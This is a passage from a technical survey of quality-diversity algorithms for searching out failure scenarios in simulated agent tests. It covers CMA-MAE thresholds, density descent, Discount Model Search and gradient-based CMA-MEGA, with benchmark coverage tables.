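No single type of emitter performed best in every case, so Cully combined them in Multi-Emitter MAP-Elites and added a fourth type, which is MAP-Elites with the line operator. The algorithm keeps twelve emitters active at any time, chosen from a pool with twelve of each type. An emitter based on CMA-ES stays active until it converges or a generation adds nothing to the archive, and then the algorithm replaces it.

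To fill free places, the algorithm uses a bandit method, a rule for choosing repeatedly between options whose payoffs are unknown. It takes the emitters with the highest values of

R(e) + ζ√(log t / N(e)).

R(e) is the share of emitter e's scenarios that entered the archive, t is the number of selections so far, and N(e) is how many of those selections were of e. The second term favors emitters that have rarely been selected, and ζ, set to 0.05, controls how strongly. Only the last 50 generations count, because the best type of emitter changes as the archive fills.

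Cully compared the mixture with MAP-Elites and with each type of CMA-ME emitter on six tasks, including the sphere, a simulated arm with 100 joints and a six-legged walking robot. Each run had 20,000 generations of 600 evaluations. MAP-Elites with the line operator did very well on the arm and on one of the two walking tasks but badly on the sphere. The CMA-ME variants also did well on some tasks and poorly on others. The mixture was at or near the top on all six. Cully describes it as never worse than the best competitor, but MAP-Elites did better on the arm according to his own significance test.

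The bandit method added little to the final result. A fixed set with three emitters of each type reached nearly the same QD-scores, though on the arm it took twice as many generations. The bandit's choices varied a lot for about 2,500 generations, or 1.5 million evaluations, and then became roughly even. A test with 10,000 evaluations would end after 17 generations of this size, before the bandit had filled its 50-generation memory. With slow simulators, a fixed mixture is more sensible unless the batches are much smaller.

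A search for diverse teams of agents, published in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), uses a fixed mixture of this kind. It runs CMA-ES emitters, then an emitter that swaps partners between two teams from the archive. The CMA-ES emitters restart from random elites every 25 iterations, so some start from teams produced by a swap.

### When most scenarios score zero

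Emitters that follow f need scenarios with different values of f. If the agent handles nearly every scenario and f is zero unless it fails, an optimizing emitter has nothing to rank in most generations. *Sparse Reward Exploration via Novelty Search and Emitters* (Paolo, Coninx and colleagues, 2021) studies the corresponding problem for robots that earn a reward only in a few small regions. Its algorithm, SERENE, separates finding these regions from improving the rewards within them.

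SERENE explores with novelty search, which doesn't use f and keeps the solutions whose measures are furthest, on average, from those of their nearest neighbours. When it finds a solution with a reward, it starts an emitter there. It runs the emitter briefly and drops it if the average reward hasn't risen. From the remaining emitters, it chooses one that no other beats on both recent improvement and novelty. SERENE alternates its budget between exploring and improving, and continues as novelty search if it never finds a reward. Its emitters use a basic evolutionary algorithm instead of CMA-ES, because a covariance estimate is unreliable when a generation has fewer members than there are parameters.

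On four simulated tasks, including a maze and an arm that pushes a ball, SERENE explored about as widely as pure novelty search. It came close to the maximum reward in the easier regions within 100,000 evaluations. CMA-ME explored less consistently and improved its rewards slowly, but Paolo and colleagues tested it only with optimizing emitters, which had the lowest coverage on the sphere. Random direction emitters, which rank scenarios without f, might have done better.

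### Thousands of parameters

For n parameters, a full covariance matrix has n² entries, and the time to draw and process one scenario also grows with n². This hardly matters for the six or nine parameters of the robot tests, but for a neural network with 20,000 parameters, each emitter would need a matrix with 400 million entries. *Training Diverse High-Dimensional Controllers by Scaling Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (Tjanaka, Fontaine and colleagues, 2022) replaces the full matrix in CMA-MAE with approximations that need less time and memory. One keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, so the cloud can stretch along single parameters but not along combinations of them. Another describes the cloud by a small number of directions, 40 in the paper's experiments, which allows some combinations. A third uses a round cloud of fixed size and moves only its centre.

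Each version ran for two million evaluations. With 1,000 parameters, a run on the sphere took 196 minutes with the full matrix, 13 with the 40 directions and 4 with the diagonal. The approximations lost almost no quality. With 100 parameters, the full matrix covered 64% of the archive, the 40 directions 65% and the diagonal 66%, while the fixed cloud covered 1%. On this benchmark, an emitter seems to benefit from adapting its step size but hardly at all from learning which parameters should change together. The diagonal version also matched the full one on a simulated arm whose objective does depend on combinations of parameters.

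On the benchmark with 1,000 parameters, every version still covered 3% or less, and methods that use gradients do far better. The versions that need less computation did better at training controllers for four simulated walking robots, each with about 20,000 parameters. After a million evaluations, the diagonal version had a higher QD-score than a leading method based on reinforcement learning on two robots, showed no significant difference on a third and scored well below it on the fourth. It took less than half as long as that method on all four. The robots started each run in a random state, so some controllers had entered the archive through one lucky run. Before comparing the methods, the researchers ran every elite ten more times and built a new archive from the averages.

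## What happens when many scenarios fail equally badly?

A simulated run usually ends when the agent completes its task or reaches a time limit. In the joystick test the limit was ten seconds, so every scenario in which the arm never reached the right bottle scored exactly 10, whether the arm had stopped just short or gone to the wrong bottle. A test that records only whether a car crashed also gives every crash the same score. The objective is flat in such regions, and CMA-ME learns very little there.

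Suppose an emitter has reached a group of layouts that all time out. The first timeout in an empty cell has an archive improvement Δ of 10. Later timeouts in that cell have a Δ of 0 because the elite there already scores 10. Once every cell within the emitter's reach holds a timeout, all the scenarios in a generation tie. CMA-ES updates its search using only the ranking, so a tie gives it no direction. The emitter then restarts from a random elite, which may well be near other timeouts.

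CMA-ME can also leave a good region too early when the objective isn't flat. Suppose the most severe failure in a cell scores 100. The emitter first finds a failure that scores 90, and because the cell was empty, Δ is 90. It then finds the failure that scores 100, but Δ is now only 10. A mild failure that scores 30 in a new cell ranks higher, so the emitter moves away just as it reaches the worst failures.

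### An acceptance threshold in every cell

Fontaine and Nikolaidis designed CMA-MAE (Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing) to solve both problems. CMA-ME compares a new scenario with the elite in its cell, whereas CMA-MAE compares it with a threshold t. Each cell has its own threshold, which starts at the same value t₀ in every cell and rises gradually.

1. The emitter draws a scenario, and the simulator returns f and m.
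2. The improvement is Δ = f − t, where t is the threshold of the cell in which the scenario lands.
3. If f is above t, the scenario takes the cell, and the threshold becomes t ← (1 − α)t + αf.
4. The emitter ranks its generation by Δ and updates its cloud with the CMA-ES formulas.

The archive learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. The update moves the threshold a fraction α of the way from its old value to the new score.

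Suppose five scenarios in a row land in the same cell and each scores 100. Under CMA-ME, their improvements are 100, 0, 0, 0 and 0. With α = 0.5 and t₀ = 0, the thresholds are 0, 50, 75, 87.5 and 93.75, so the improvements are 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25. The cell therefore becomes less attractive gradually. In the earlier example, with α = 0.1, the failure that scores 90 raises the threshold only to 9. The next failure, which scores 100, has an improvement of 91 and easily outranks the mild failure in the new cell.

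As a side effect, a milder failure can replace a more severe one. With α = 0.5, a single score of 100 sets the threshold to 50, so a later scenario that scores 60 would replace the one that scored 100. Fontaine and Nikolaidis therefore stored the best scenario from each cell separately, and a tester should do the same.

At α = 0, the thresholds stay at t₀. Ranking by f − t₀ gives the same order as ranking by f, so the method becomes CMA-ES, except that it restarts from elites in the archive. At α = 1, each scenario that beats a cell's threshold raises it to that scenario's f, so the threshold equals the elite's f. If t₀ is also a very large negative number, every scenario that fills a new cell outranks every scenario that replaces an elite, and the ranking is the same as in the original CMA-ME.

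Values in between determine how long an emitter stays. If every scenario in a cell scores C, then after k of them the threshold is

t = C − (C − t₀)(1 − α)ᵏ,

and the next one has an improvement of (C − t₀)(1 − α)ᵏ. Take a cell where every run times out at 10 seconds, next to an unvisited cell where runs take 6 seconds, with t₀ = 0. CMA-ME prefers the second cell after one timeout. CMA-MAE prefers it once 10(1 − α)ᵏ falls below 6, which takes 5 timeouts with α = 0.1 and 51 with α = 0.01. Those extra visits are useful if the first cell may contain worse failures, but they are wasted if no run can score above 10.

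### Why the search moves towards rarely visited cells

If every scenario has the same score, the improvement Δ depends only on k, the number of earlier visits to the cell, so ranking by Δ puts the least visited cells first. Fontaine and Nikolaidis prove this and call the behavior density descent, because the search moves toward the cells where the archive has recorded the fewest scenarios. An emitter surrounded by timeouts now has a direction to search in, since a cell visited three times ranks above one visited twenty times, and an empty cell ranks above both. On a flat objective, every α strictly between 0 and 1 gives the same order.

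The proof requires t₀ to be below the flat score. If an agent passes most scenarios with f = 0 and t₀ is also 0, those scenarios never exceed their thresholds, so they all have a Δ of 0. Setting t₀ below zero lets the search spread through the successes until it finds a failure. Lowering t₀ seems to do little harm. On the linear projection benchmark with the sphere objective, where f runs from 0 to 100, CMA-MAE covered about 84% of the archive whether t₀ was −80 or 0.

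A high t₀ acts as a minimum score. With t₀ = 80, coverage fell to 44% on the sphere function and 11% on the Rastrigin function, because cells whose best possible score was below 80 stayed empty. A tester uninterested in mild failures could set a high t₀ deliberately, but would then lose those failures as stepping stones to more severe ones.

For objectives that aren't flat, Fontaine and Nikolaidis conjecture, but have not proved, that the emitter will first climb towards high scores. As the thresholds there rise, the differences between f and t should even out, and the search should then spread as it does on a flat objective. Their runs followed this pattern.

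When testers run many simulations in parallel, two scenarios from one batch can land in the same cell, and the final threshold then depends on which of them the archive processes first. If both beat the threshold in either order, the two possible final thresholds differ by α² times the gap between the scenarios' scores, which is negligible at α = 0.01. Fontaine and Nikolaidis also give a rule that doesn't depend on the order. If c scenarios with average score f̄ beat the old threshold t, the new threshold is (1 − α)ᶜt + (1 − (1 − α)ᶜ)f̄.

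### How much the thresholds help

The main comparison used the linear projection benchmark with 100 parameters and an archive of 100 by 100 cells. Fontaine and Nikolaidis added a "plateau" objective, which is constant while every parameter stays between −5.12 and 5.12 and decreases when any parameter leaves that range. They also used a simulated arm with 100 joints, where the measures are the gripper's position and at most 80.2% of the cells can be filled. Each run had 10,000 iterations of 540 scenarios, or 5.4 million evaluations, and α was 0.01. The table lists average coverage over 20 trials.

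| Method | Sphere | Rastrigin | Plateau | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 50.8% | 47.9% | 47.1% | 74.1% |
| MAP-Elites with the line operator | 60.4% | 56.5% | 52.2% | 75.6% |
| CMA-ME | 42.8% | 53.1% | 34.5% | 75.9% |
| CMA-MAE | 83.3% | 80.5% | 79.3% | 79.2% |

CMA-MAE also had the highest QD-score on all four. CMA-ME is somewhat stronger than its figures suggest. To compare only the rankings, Fontaine and Nikolaidis switched off the rule that restarts an emitter after a generation without improvement, and they changed how the emitter selects scenarios. With the original rules, CMA-ME covered 51% of the archive on the plateau instead of 35%, still far below CMA-MAE.

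The exact value of α matters little as long as it isn't at either extreme. On the sphere, coverage was 6% at α = 0, 79% at 0.001, 83% at 0.01, 76% at 0.1 and 44% at 1. On the plateau, α = 0.1 did best, with 83% coverage, probably because a threshold that rises faster makes the emitter accept a small penalty sooner to reach new cells.

A finer archive needs a larger α, because the same scenarios are spread over more cells and each threshold rises less often. If the new archive has r times as many cells, the equivalent rate is

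α₂ = 1 − (1 − α₁)ʳ.

Going from 100 to 200 divisions on both axes quadruples the number of cells, so 0.01 becomes 0.039. With this correction, CMA-MAE's QD-score per cell stayed about the same across 25 archive sizes. CMA-ME got worse with larger cells, and MAP-Elites got worse with smaller ones.

### When a whole generation lands in a few cells

A threshold can guide an emitter only if the scenarios in a generation land in different cells. On the linear projection benchmark with 1,000 parameters, CMA-MAE's performance collapsed when the archive was coarser than 200 by 200. Fontaine and Nikolaidis attribute this to distortion so strong that solutions spread widely across parameter space fell into a single cell. Smaller cells solved the problem on this benchmark. With the sphere objective, CMA-MAE covered 32% of a 300 by 300 archive, compared with 23% for MAP-Elites with the line operator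 and 3% for CMA-ME.

With many measures, this solution requires too much memory. For ten measures, 100 divisions per axis would take 10²⁰ cells, and an archive of 10,000 cells has only about 2.5 divisions per axis. This is why the 540 scenarios of an iteration filled only about 30 cells in the ten-measure experiment described earlier.

Tjanaka and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two equally severe scenarios in one cell, one of which lies close to an unvisited neighbouring cell. Moving further in that scenario's direction would reach the new cell. But both scenarios are compared with the same threshold and have the same Δ, so Δ doesn't steer the emitter toward the new cell. On the ten-measure sphere, CMA-MAE covered 7% of the archive, while MAP-Elites with the line operator, which doesn't adapt its steps, covered 29%.

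### Ranking by density

An alternative is to measure how crowded the exact point m(θ) is, instead of the cell that contains it. Lee, Palaparthi and colleagues (2023), in *Density Descent for Diversity Optimization*, do this with an algorithm called Density Descent Search, or DDS. It keeps a buffer of measure values from earlier scenarios and estimates the density at a point y as

D(y) = (1 / (Nh)) Σ K(‖y − yᵢ‖ / h),

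where the yᵢ are the N points in the buffer. K is a smooth function, such as a bell curve, that is largest at zero and shrinks with distance. Each old scenario therefore adds a small hill to the density, and the bandwidth h sets how wide the hills are. CMA-ES ranks the scenarios with the lowest density first. Two scenarios in the same cell now usually have different values, and the one closer to unexplored space ranks higher.

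The buffer can't hold millions of points, so DDS keeps a random sample that represents everything found so far. The archive only records results and doesn't affect the ranking. A larger h gives a smoother density estimate but hides detail. In later experiments on linear projection with two and ten measures, Tjanaka and colleagues set h to one twentieth of a measure's range. Lee and colleagues also tried estimating the density with a neural network called a continuous normalizing flow, but its smoothness is hard to control, which made the search worse.

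DDS resembles novelty search, the method that SERENE uses to explore. Lee and colleagues prove that novelty search, combined with an optimizer that uses only rankings, is a special case of DDS. They also prove that DDS's density estimate is more stable than the distance to the nearest neighbours, which novelty search relies on. A few new scenarios nearby can drastically change that distance, but they change an average over thousands of hills only slightly. This stability helps CMA-ES, which works poorly if the ranking keeps changing. Lee and colleagues tested DDS on four problems, and it outperformed earlier methods on three of them.

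DDS is weak for failure search because it ignores f. It explores successes and failures with equal effort, and finds a cell's severe failures only by chance. On the sphere with two measures, DDS covered 71% of the archive and MAP-Elites 51%, but MAP-Elites had the higher QD-score, 4,163 against 3,156. DDS is a reasonable choice if the tester only wants to know which combinations of measures can occur, or if almost every scenario has the same score.

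### A network that predicts the threshold

Discount Model Search, or DMS, combines the smoothness of DDS with CMA-MAE's use of the objective. Tjanaka and colleagues replace the table of thresholds with a small neural network that maps m to a threshold t̂(m). The emitters use the improvement, Δ = f − t̂(m), as they do in CMA-MAE. The archive still keeps the best scenario in each cell.

After every iteration, the network trains on the new scenarios and on the centres of 100 randomly chosen empty cells. If f is above t̂(m), a new scenario's target is (1 − α)t̂(m) + αf, which is CMA-MAE's update rule. Otherwise, its target is the network's current output. The target for each empty cell is the starting value t₀. Without the empty cells, the network produced arbitrary high thresholds in regions where it had no data, and the emitters avoided those regions as if they had already explored them. Using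 ten empty cells per iteration worked about as well as using a thousand.

The table gives coverage after 5.4 million evaluations on linear projection with 100 parameters and 10,000 cells. "Flat" means f is 1 everywhere. The last column gives the total computing time for the sphere with ten measures.

| Method | Flat, 2 measures | Flat, 10 measures | Sphere, 2 measures | Sphere, 10 measures | Time |
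|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 43% | 1% | 51% | 2% | 3 min |
| MAP-Elites with the line operator | 45% | 8% | 60% | 29% | 4 min |
| CMA-MAE | 57% | 16% | 81% | 7% | 6 min |
| DDS | 70% | 60% | 71% | 60% | 59 min |
| DMS | 79% | 80% | 96% | 89% | 15 min |

DMS covers the most in all four columns. Surprisingly, it beats DDS even on the flat objective, although DDS only spreads solutions out. With two measures, CMA-MAE covers 57% on the flat objective, compared with 79% on the plateau. The plateau's penalty probably helped by keeping parameters in the range where they count in full. A region of timeouts may offer no such help, so 57% is the more cautious guide to how well per-cell thresholds can work there.

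The results with ten measures need a caveat, because DMS and CMA-MAE used different restart rules. DMS restarted its emitters every 100 iterations, while CMA-MAE restarted them only when CMA-ES converged. When Tjanaka and colleagues gave DMS CMA-MAE's rule, its coverage on the flat objective with ten measures fell from 80% to about 21%, not far above CMA-MAE's 16%. They suspect that an emitter can exploit the network by making tiny moves to nearby points whose predicted threshold is still low, and that regular restarts interrupt this. CMA-MAE might also have done better with regular restarts. With two measures, both methods used the same rule and DMS still did clearly better.

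Slow thresholds also seem to matter less for DMS than for CMA-MAE. At α = 1, DMS covered 97% of the archive on the sphere with two measures, whereas CMA-MAE covered 44% in the earlier test. Much of the gain may therefore come from the smoothness of the network. But the network's predictions contain errors, and Tjanaka and colleagues suggest that these could cause the algorithm to rank scenarios wrongly when they differ only slightly in f. On the simulated arm, where distortion is weak, DMS and CMA-MAE were almost level, with 80.2% and 79.2%.

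Training the network adds about nine minutes to the run with ten measures, or a tenth of a millisecond per scenario. This hardly matters for a test like the package task, where one evaluation takes two minutes. The number of evaluations is a bigger concern, because 10,000 evaluations would cover fewer than 20 iterations of the size used here. None of these benchmarks involves an agent, so it is still unknown how much DMS would improve a search for failures.

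### Images as measures

Because DMS can handle many measures, Tjanaka and colleagues also tried using whole images as measures. The user supplies a set of example images instead of designing a measure function, and each image becomes the centre of a cell. A new solution goes to the cell whose image it most resembles.

In one task, the search arranges triangles to imitate 1,000 small pictures, so the measures are the 784 pixels of the result. For handwritten digits, every method filled at least 98% of the cells, and DMS and CMA-MAE did equally well. For pictures of clothing, DMS filled 72%, CMA-MAE 64% and MAP-Elites with the line operator 57%. The comparison excluded DDS because estimating the density takes too long with so many measures. Training the network added almost nothing to the total time, because rendering and comparing the images took most of it.

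In a harder task, 10,000 landscape photographs served as cells, and the algorithms searched an image generator's outputs for the face of a hiker who would fit each landscape. DMS filled only 3.8% of the cells and CMA-MAE 1.6%. The two versions of MAP-Elites filled more, but they used inputs far outside the generator's training range, which gave them large negative QD-scores. In principle, a tester could use camera images as cells in the same way and search for a failure that resembles each one. The results would depend on how the program measures resemblance, which required a separate neural network in the hiker task.

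## What do gradients add when they can be computed?

The methods described so far evaluate many scenarios and compare the results to learn which way to search. If a computer can differentiate f and m, it can find a good direction from a single scenario. The gradient ∇f lists the rate at which f changes as each of the n scenario parameters increases. A short step along ∇f raises f more than an equally short step in any other direction. Each measure has a gradient too. In 2021, Fontaine and Nikolaidis introduced the name differentiable quality diversity (DQD) for problems in which the objective and all the measures are differentiable.

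The benefit of gradients grows with the number of parameters, n. A short step along a measure's gradient changes the measure about √n times as much as a typical step of the same length in a random direction. That factor is about 32 with 1,000 parameters, but only 2.4 in the package test, which has six. The advantage is smaller over an emitter that has adapted its cloud, because it already does better than random steps.

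### Branching along the gradients

Following ∇f alone would lead to one severe failure. To fill an archive, Fontaine and Nikolaidis also step along the gradients of the measures:

θ' = θ + c₀∇f + Σcⱼ∇mⱼ, with j running from 1 to k.

A positive coefficient c₀ pushes the scenario towards worse agent performance. The sign and size of each cⱼ determine which way the scenario moves along measure j, and how far. Different coefficients lead from the same θ to different parts of the archive, so the search branches like a tree. Fontaine and Nikolaidis call this a gradient arborescence, after the term for a directed tree in graph theory.

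The gradient-based algorithms scale every gradient to length 1 before taking a step. Otherwise the choice of units would affect the search, since a distance in centimetres has a gradient a hundred times as long as the same distance in metres.

Suppose the parameters are x and y, the objective is f = 1 − x² − y², and the only measure is m = x + y. The search is at (0.6, 0), where f = 0.64 and m = 0.6. At that point, the gradient of f is (−1.2, 0) and the gradient of m is (1, 1). Scaled to unit length, they become (−1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71).

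- The coefficients (0.1, 0.3) lead to (0.71, 0.21), where m is about 0.92 and f about 0.45.
- The coefficients (0.1, −0.3) lead to (0.29, −0.21), where m is about 0.08 and f about 0.87.

The two steps from the same point reach cells on either side of it. In the first step, f falls even though c₀ is positive, because increasing x + y also moves away from the peak of f at the origin, and the step along the measure is three times as long as the step along the gradient of f.

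### OMG-MEGA and CMA-MEGA

The simpler of the two algorithms, OMG-MEGA (Objective and Measure Gradient MAP-Elites via a Gradient Arborescence), is MAP-Elites with a different way of changing elites. It picks a random elite, draws the coefficients from a Gaussian of fixed width and takes the step. It uses the absolute value of the objective's coefficient, c₀, so the objective's part of the step is always in the direction that increases the objective.

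OMG-MEGA covered much more of the archive when its gradients were scaled. On the simulated arm, now with 1,000 joints, it covered 44% with scaling and 7% without. The measures' gradients there were about ten thousand times as long as the objective's. On the linear projection benchmark with the sphere objective, it covered 92% with scaling and 67% without. The sphere's gradient gets longer with distance from the peak, so without scaling it outweighed the measures' gradients far away from it and kept pulling the search back to the peak.

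CMA-MEGA (Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Elites via a Gradient Arborescence) uses CMA-ES to learn which coefficients work. One iteration goes as follows.

1. Evaluate the current scenario θ, compute all its gradients and scale them. Offer θ to the archive.
2. Draw λ lists of coefficients from a Gaussian and use each to make a new scenario from θ.
3. Evaluate these scenarios, without computing their gradients, and offer them to the archive.
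4. Rank them as CMA-ME does, with those that filled new cells first.
5. Move θ by a weighted average of the best steps, and update the Gaussian with the CMA-ES formulas.
6. If nothing entered the archive, restart from a random elite with a fresh Gaussian.

Suppose the cell at 0.08 in the example above already holds an elite with f = 0.9, while the cell at 0.92 is empty. The milder scenario then has a Δ of 0.45, and the more severe one has a Δ of −0.03. CMA-ES makes positive values of c₁ more likely, and θ moves towards the empty part of the archive.

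CMA-ME samples all n parameters from its Gaussian, so the covariance matrix has n × n entries. CMA-MEGA samples only one coefficient for the gradient of the objective and one for the gradient of each of the k measures, so its matrix has (k + 1) × (k + 1) entries. With 1,000 parameters and two measures, the number of entries drops from a million to nine. The gradients already specify how the parameters should change together, so CMA-ES only has to learn how to mix the gradients. However, every scenario in a generation lies in the small slice of parameter space that the gradients at θ span.

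CMA-MEGA also needs few gradients. Fontaine and Nikolaidis used λ = 36, so each iteration runs 37 evaluations but computes gradients at only one point. OMG-MEGA computes gradients for every scenario it generates, which can take more compute than the evaluations when f and m are large neural networks.

### The 2021 results

Fontaine and Nikolaidis ran every method for 10,000 iterations. The linear projection and the arm each had 1,000 parameters and an archive of 100 by 100 cells. In the last column, the parameters are the 512 numbers that StyleGAN, an image generator, turns into a face. CLIP, a neural network that scores how well an image matches a text, computed the objective (a particular celebrity with short hair) and the two measures (red hair and blue eyes). The table lists average coverage.

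| Method | Sphere | Rastrigin | Arm | StyleGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 1.2% | 1.7% | 8.1% | 23.2% |
| MAP-Elites with the line operator | 14.3% | 11.8% | 35.8% | 25.7% |
| CMA-ME | 1.2% | 1.8% | 57.0% | 26.2% |
| Line operator plus ∇f | 17.4% | 8.9% | 60.3% | not run |
| OMG-MEGA | 92.1% | 77.0% | 44.1% | not run |
| CMA-MEGA | 100% | 100% | 74.2% | 8.6% |
| CMA-MEGA with Adam | 100% | 100% | 73.8% | 30.7% |

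On the linear projection, running the gradient-free algorithms for longer doesn't close the gap. With a hundred times as many iterations, CMA-ME covered 6% of the sphere archive and MAP-Elites with the line operator covered 41%. A coarse archive is known to hurt CMA-ME, but that explains little of the gap, since CMA-ME covered only 8% of an archive with 500 divisions per axis. However, this benchmark suits gradients unusually well, because a measure's gradient gives exactly the coordinated change to hundreds of parameters that random changes almost never produce.

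The fourth row is a control that adds a step along ∇f to the line operator but does not use the measures' gradients. On the sphere, it found the best possible solution but left most of the archive empty, so the gain there comes from the measures' gradients.

Adapting the gradient coefficients also helps. Near the edge of the linear projection archive, the search needs short steps, but the measures' gradients don't shrink there, so OMG-MEGA often overshoots. On the arm, OMG-MEGA reached the outermost positions but failed to fill the cells near them, and it did worse than CMA-ME. CMA-MEGA, which adapts the coefficients, came close to the arm's maximum coverage of about 80%.

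### Why CMA-MEGA failed without Adam

Adam, a standard optimizer for neural networks, gives each parameter its own step size, based on running averages of that parameter's recent steps and of their squares. Fontaine and Nikolaidis tried it as another way to move θ in step 5. It made almost no difference on the benchmarks, but on StyleGAN it raised coverage from 8.6%, the worst result in that column, to 30.7%, the best.

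They conjecture that the mapping from StyleGAN's input to the CLIP score is ill-conditioned, meaning the score changes sharply along some directions and hardly at all along others. A step short enough for the sensitive directions then makes almost no progress along the rest. Adam can compensate by lengthening some steps and shortening others. They did not test this explanation separately.

In Fontaine and Nikolaidis's 2023 experiments on StyleGAN, CMA-MAE, which uses no gradients, covered 25% of the archive, while CMA-MEGA, which does use them, covered 23%. They point out that a full covariance matrix captures some of the curvature, whereas a gradient step uses only the slope. They also searched StyleGAN2, a better-conditioned generator, through all 9,216 numbers of its input. A full covariance matrix would have had 85 million entries, so they left out CMA-ME and CMA-MAE. CMA-MEGA covered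 15% of the archive. MAP-Elites with the line operator covered 9%, and its QD-score was negative because it had strayed far from realistic inputs. CMA-MAEGA, which adds the acceptance thresholds of CMA-MAE to CMA-MEGA, covered 19%.

Gradients also make it easier to exploit errors in the objective. In the 2021 StyleGAN runs, some images that CMA-MEGA found and later replaced looked better than those left in the archive, although CLIP scored them lower. Fontaine and Nikolaidis interpret this as overfitting to CLIP. A failure search has the same weakness when the simulator or the objective is wrong.

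### Doing without cells

CMA-MEGA uses gradients to make scenarios, but it still ranks them by what happens in the archive. That part has no useful gradient, because a scenario that moves within its cell changes nothing and one that crosses a border changes the result abruptly. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, removed the cells. They treat each scenario as a lamp in measure space whose brightness is f and whose light fades with distance. The value at a point s is that of the lamp which lights it best:

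v(s) = max over i of f(θᵢ) exp(−‖s − m(θᵢ)‖² / 2σ²).

The Soft QD score is the integral of v over the whole measure space. As σ approaches zero, it becomes proportional to the ordinary QD-score of a very fine archive.

The integral is hard to compute, so their algorithm, SQUAD (Soft QD Using Approximated Diversity), maximizes a lower bound. Without constant factors, this is

Σ f(θᵢ) − Σ √(f(θᵢ)f(θⱼ)) exp(−‖m(θᵢ) − m(θⱼ)‖² / γ²),

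where the second sum runs over all pairs. The first term makes each failure more severe and the second pushes similar failures apart. Take two failures with f = 1. If they have the same measures, the total is 2 − 1 = 1, so the second one adds nothing. At distance γ the total is 1.63 and at distance 2γ it is 1.98. The tester therefore chooses how different two failures should be by setting γ, much as she would by choosing the size of the cells. A larger γ gives more diversity and a lower average f.

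SQUAD starts from a random population of fixed size and improves it with Adam. To save time, it computes the repulsion only between near neighbours. The repulsion is zero between scenarios with f = 0, which could cause trouble in a failure search. If the agent passes almost every test, nothing spreads out the scenarios it passes until it starts to fail some of them.

In *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) also avoid cells. They scatter many target points, such as 10,000, through measure space. Each target defines a separate objective, which is high if a scenario is severe and close to the target. The algorithm then looks for a much smaller set of scenarios that together cover all the targets. Because the targets fill the whole space, the algorithm keeps scenarios in the middle of the measure range, which ordinary multi-objective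 optimization would discard if it maximized the measures themselves.

One version sums the best value achieved for each target, while another focuses on the worst-served target. Both use smooth approximations of the minimum and maximum so that gradients reach more than one scenario at a time. In a test that arranges circles to imitate a picture, the second version covered 6.3% of the cells with smoothing and 0.1% without it.

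The table lists the QD-scores that Lin and colleagues report for this test and for two searches of StyleGAN2. They computed the scores by sorting the results into cells afterwards.

| Method | Circles, 5 measures | StyleGAN2, 2 measures | StyleGAN2, 7 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-MEGA | 3,540 | 8,700 | 270 |
| CMA-MAEGA | 4,589 | 6,820 | 390 |
| SQUAD | 5,086 | 13,410 | 2,550 |
| Targets, sum of best values | 5,628 | 6,260 | 3,080 |
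| Targets, worst served | 5,678 | 7,380 | 2,950 |

The methods without cells have the clearest advantage with seven measures, where an archive of fixed size has very large cells. With two measures, SQUAD is well ahead and both target methods fall below CMA-MEGA. SQUAD's elites in the circles test also had a higher average f, 83 against 76 for the target methods. On the linear projection with the Rastrigin objective, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis found SQUAD slightly behind CMA-MEGA and CMA-MAEGA with four measures and ahead of both with eight and sixteen. However, its QD-score did not differ significantly from CMA-MAEGA's with eight or sixteen. On StyleGAN2, CMA-MAEGA scores higher than CMA-MEGA with seven measures but lower with two, the reverse of the 2023 result. The benefit of thresholds in DQD therefore seems to depend on the set-up.

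### Parameters that cannot change gradually

Some scenario parameters are choices, such as whether a kitchen tile holds a stove or a sink, so a search cannot take a small step from one value to another. Boige, Richard and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Quality Diversity for the Illumination of Discrete Spaces*, use gradients to decide which choice to change. Their algorithm, ME-GIDE, picks an elite and combines f and the measures with random weights, as OMG-MEGA does. The gradient of this combination has an entry for every possible value at every position. ME-GIDE estimates the effect δ of a change by subtracting the entry for the current value from the entry for the new one.

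The algorithm then picks one change at random, with probability proportional to exp(δ/T). It nearly always picks the change that looks best when T is low, but all changes become about equally likely as T gets high. ME-GIDE adjusts T during the search to keep the randomness at a chosen level.

ME-GIDE uses one gradient computation to estimate the effect of every possible single change to a discrete input. In one test, the input to an image generator had 1,024 positions with about 512 possible values each, which makes about half a million possible changes. ME-GIDE had a higher QD-score than MAP-Elites and CMA-ME in all four tests, and a higher score than OMG-MEGA in three. The method requires f and m to accept values between the allowed ones, because otherwise they have no gradient. Neural networks usually accept such values, but a simulator has no rule for an object that is 70% stove and 30%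 sink.

### When is a failure search differentiable?

Nikolaidis states that scenario generation is not a DQD problem. He argues that gradients are typically unavailable because the agents interact with their environment and because the objective and measures are often not differentiable. In the package test, for example, a program computing ∇f has to follow the effect of moving one package by a millimetre through every step of the run, multiplying the derivatives along the way.

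The first link is the simulator, which computes new positions and speeds from the old ones at each time step. A program can differentiate this calculation only if the simulator's code supports it, and many simulators return only the result, without derivatives.

Contacts are a problem even when the code can compute gradients. A gripper that touches a package pushes it, but one that passes a millimetre away doesn't move it. The outcome may vary smoothly on either side of this boundary, but the gradient on one side doesn't reflect the jump to the other, and failures often lie just beyond such a jump.

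The tester can differentiate the tested agent if it is a neural network that turns observations directly into movements and she has access to its weights. If the agent takes camera images as input, the program that renders them must be differentiable as well. The package robot instead chooses which package to head for. A small change in the layout usually doesn't affect this choice but occasionally reverses it, so the gradient doesn't reflect the decision that caused the failure.

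The gradient is zero wherever the objective is flat, as it is among runs that time out. An objective that records only whether a car crashed is flat almost everywhere, with jumps between its two values. Gradients therefore can't guide the search among equally bad failures, and the tester has to find a smoother objective, such as how close the car came to another one.

Measures differ in how easily their gradients can be computed. The distance between two packages can be computed directly from θ, so its gradient doesn't require a simulator. The highest probability that the robot gave to a wrong package depends on the whole run. A count, such as the number of times the robot replanned, changes only in jumps.

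If one step of the computation can't be differentiated, a search can estimate the gradients from extra runs or differentiate a neural network that imitates the simulator. Bhatt and colleagues used the second method with CMA-MAEGA.

### Gradients in driving tests

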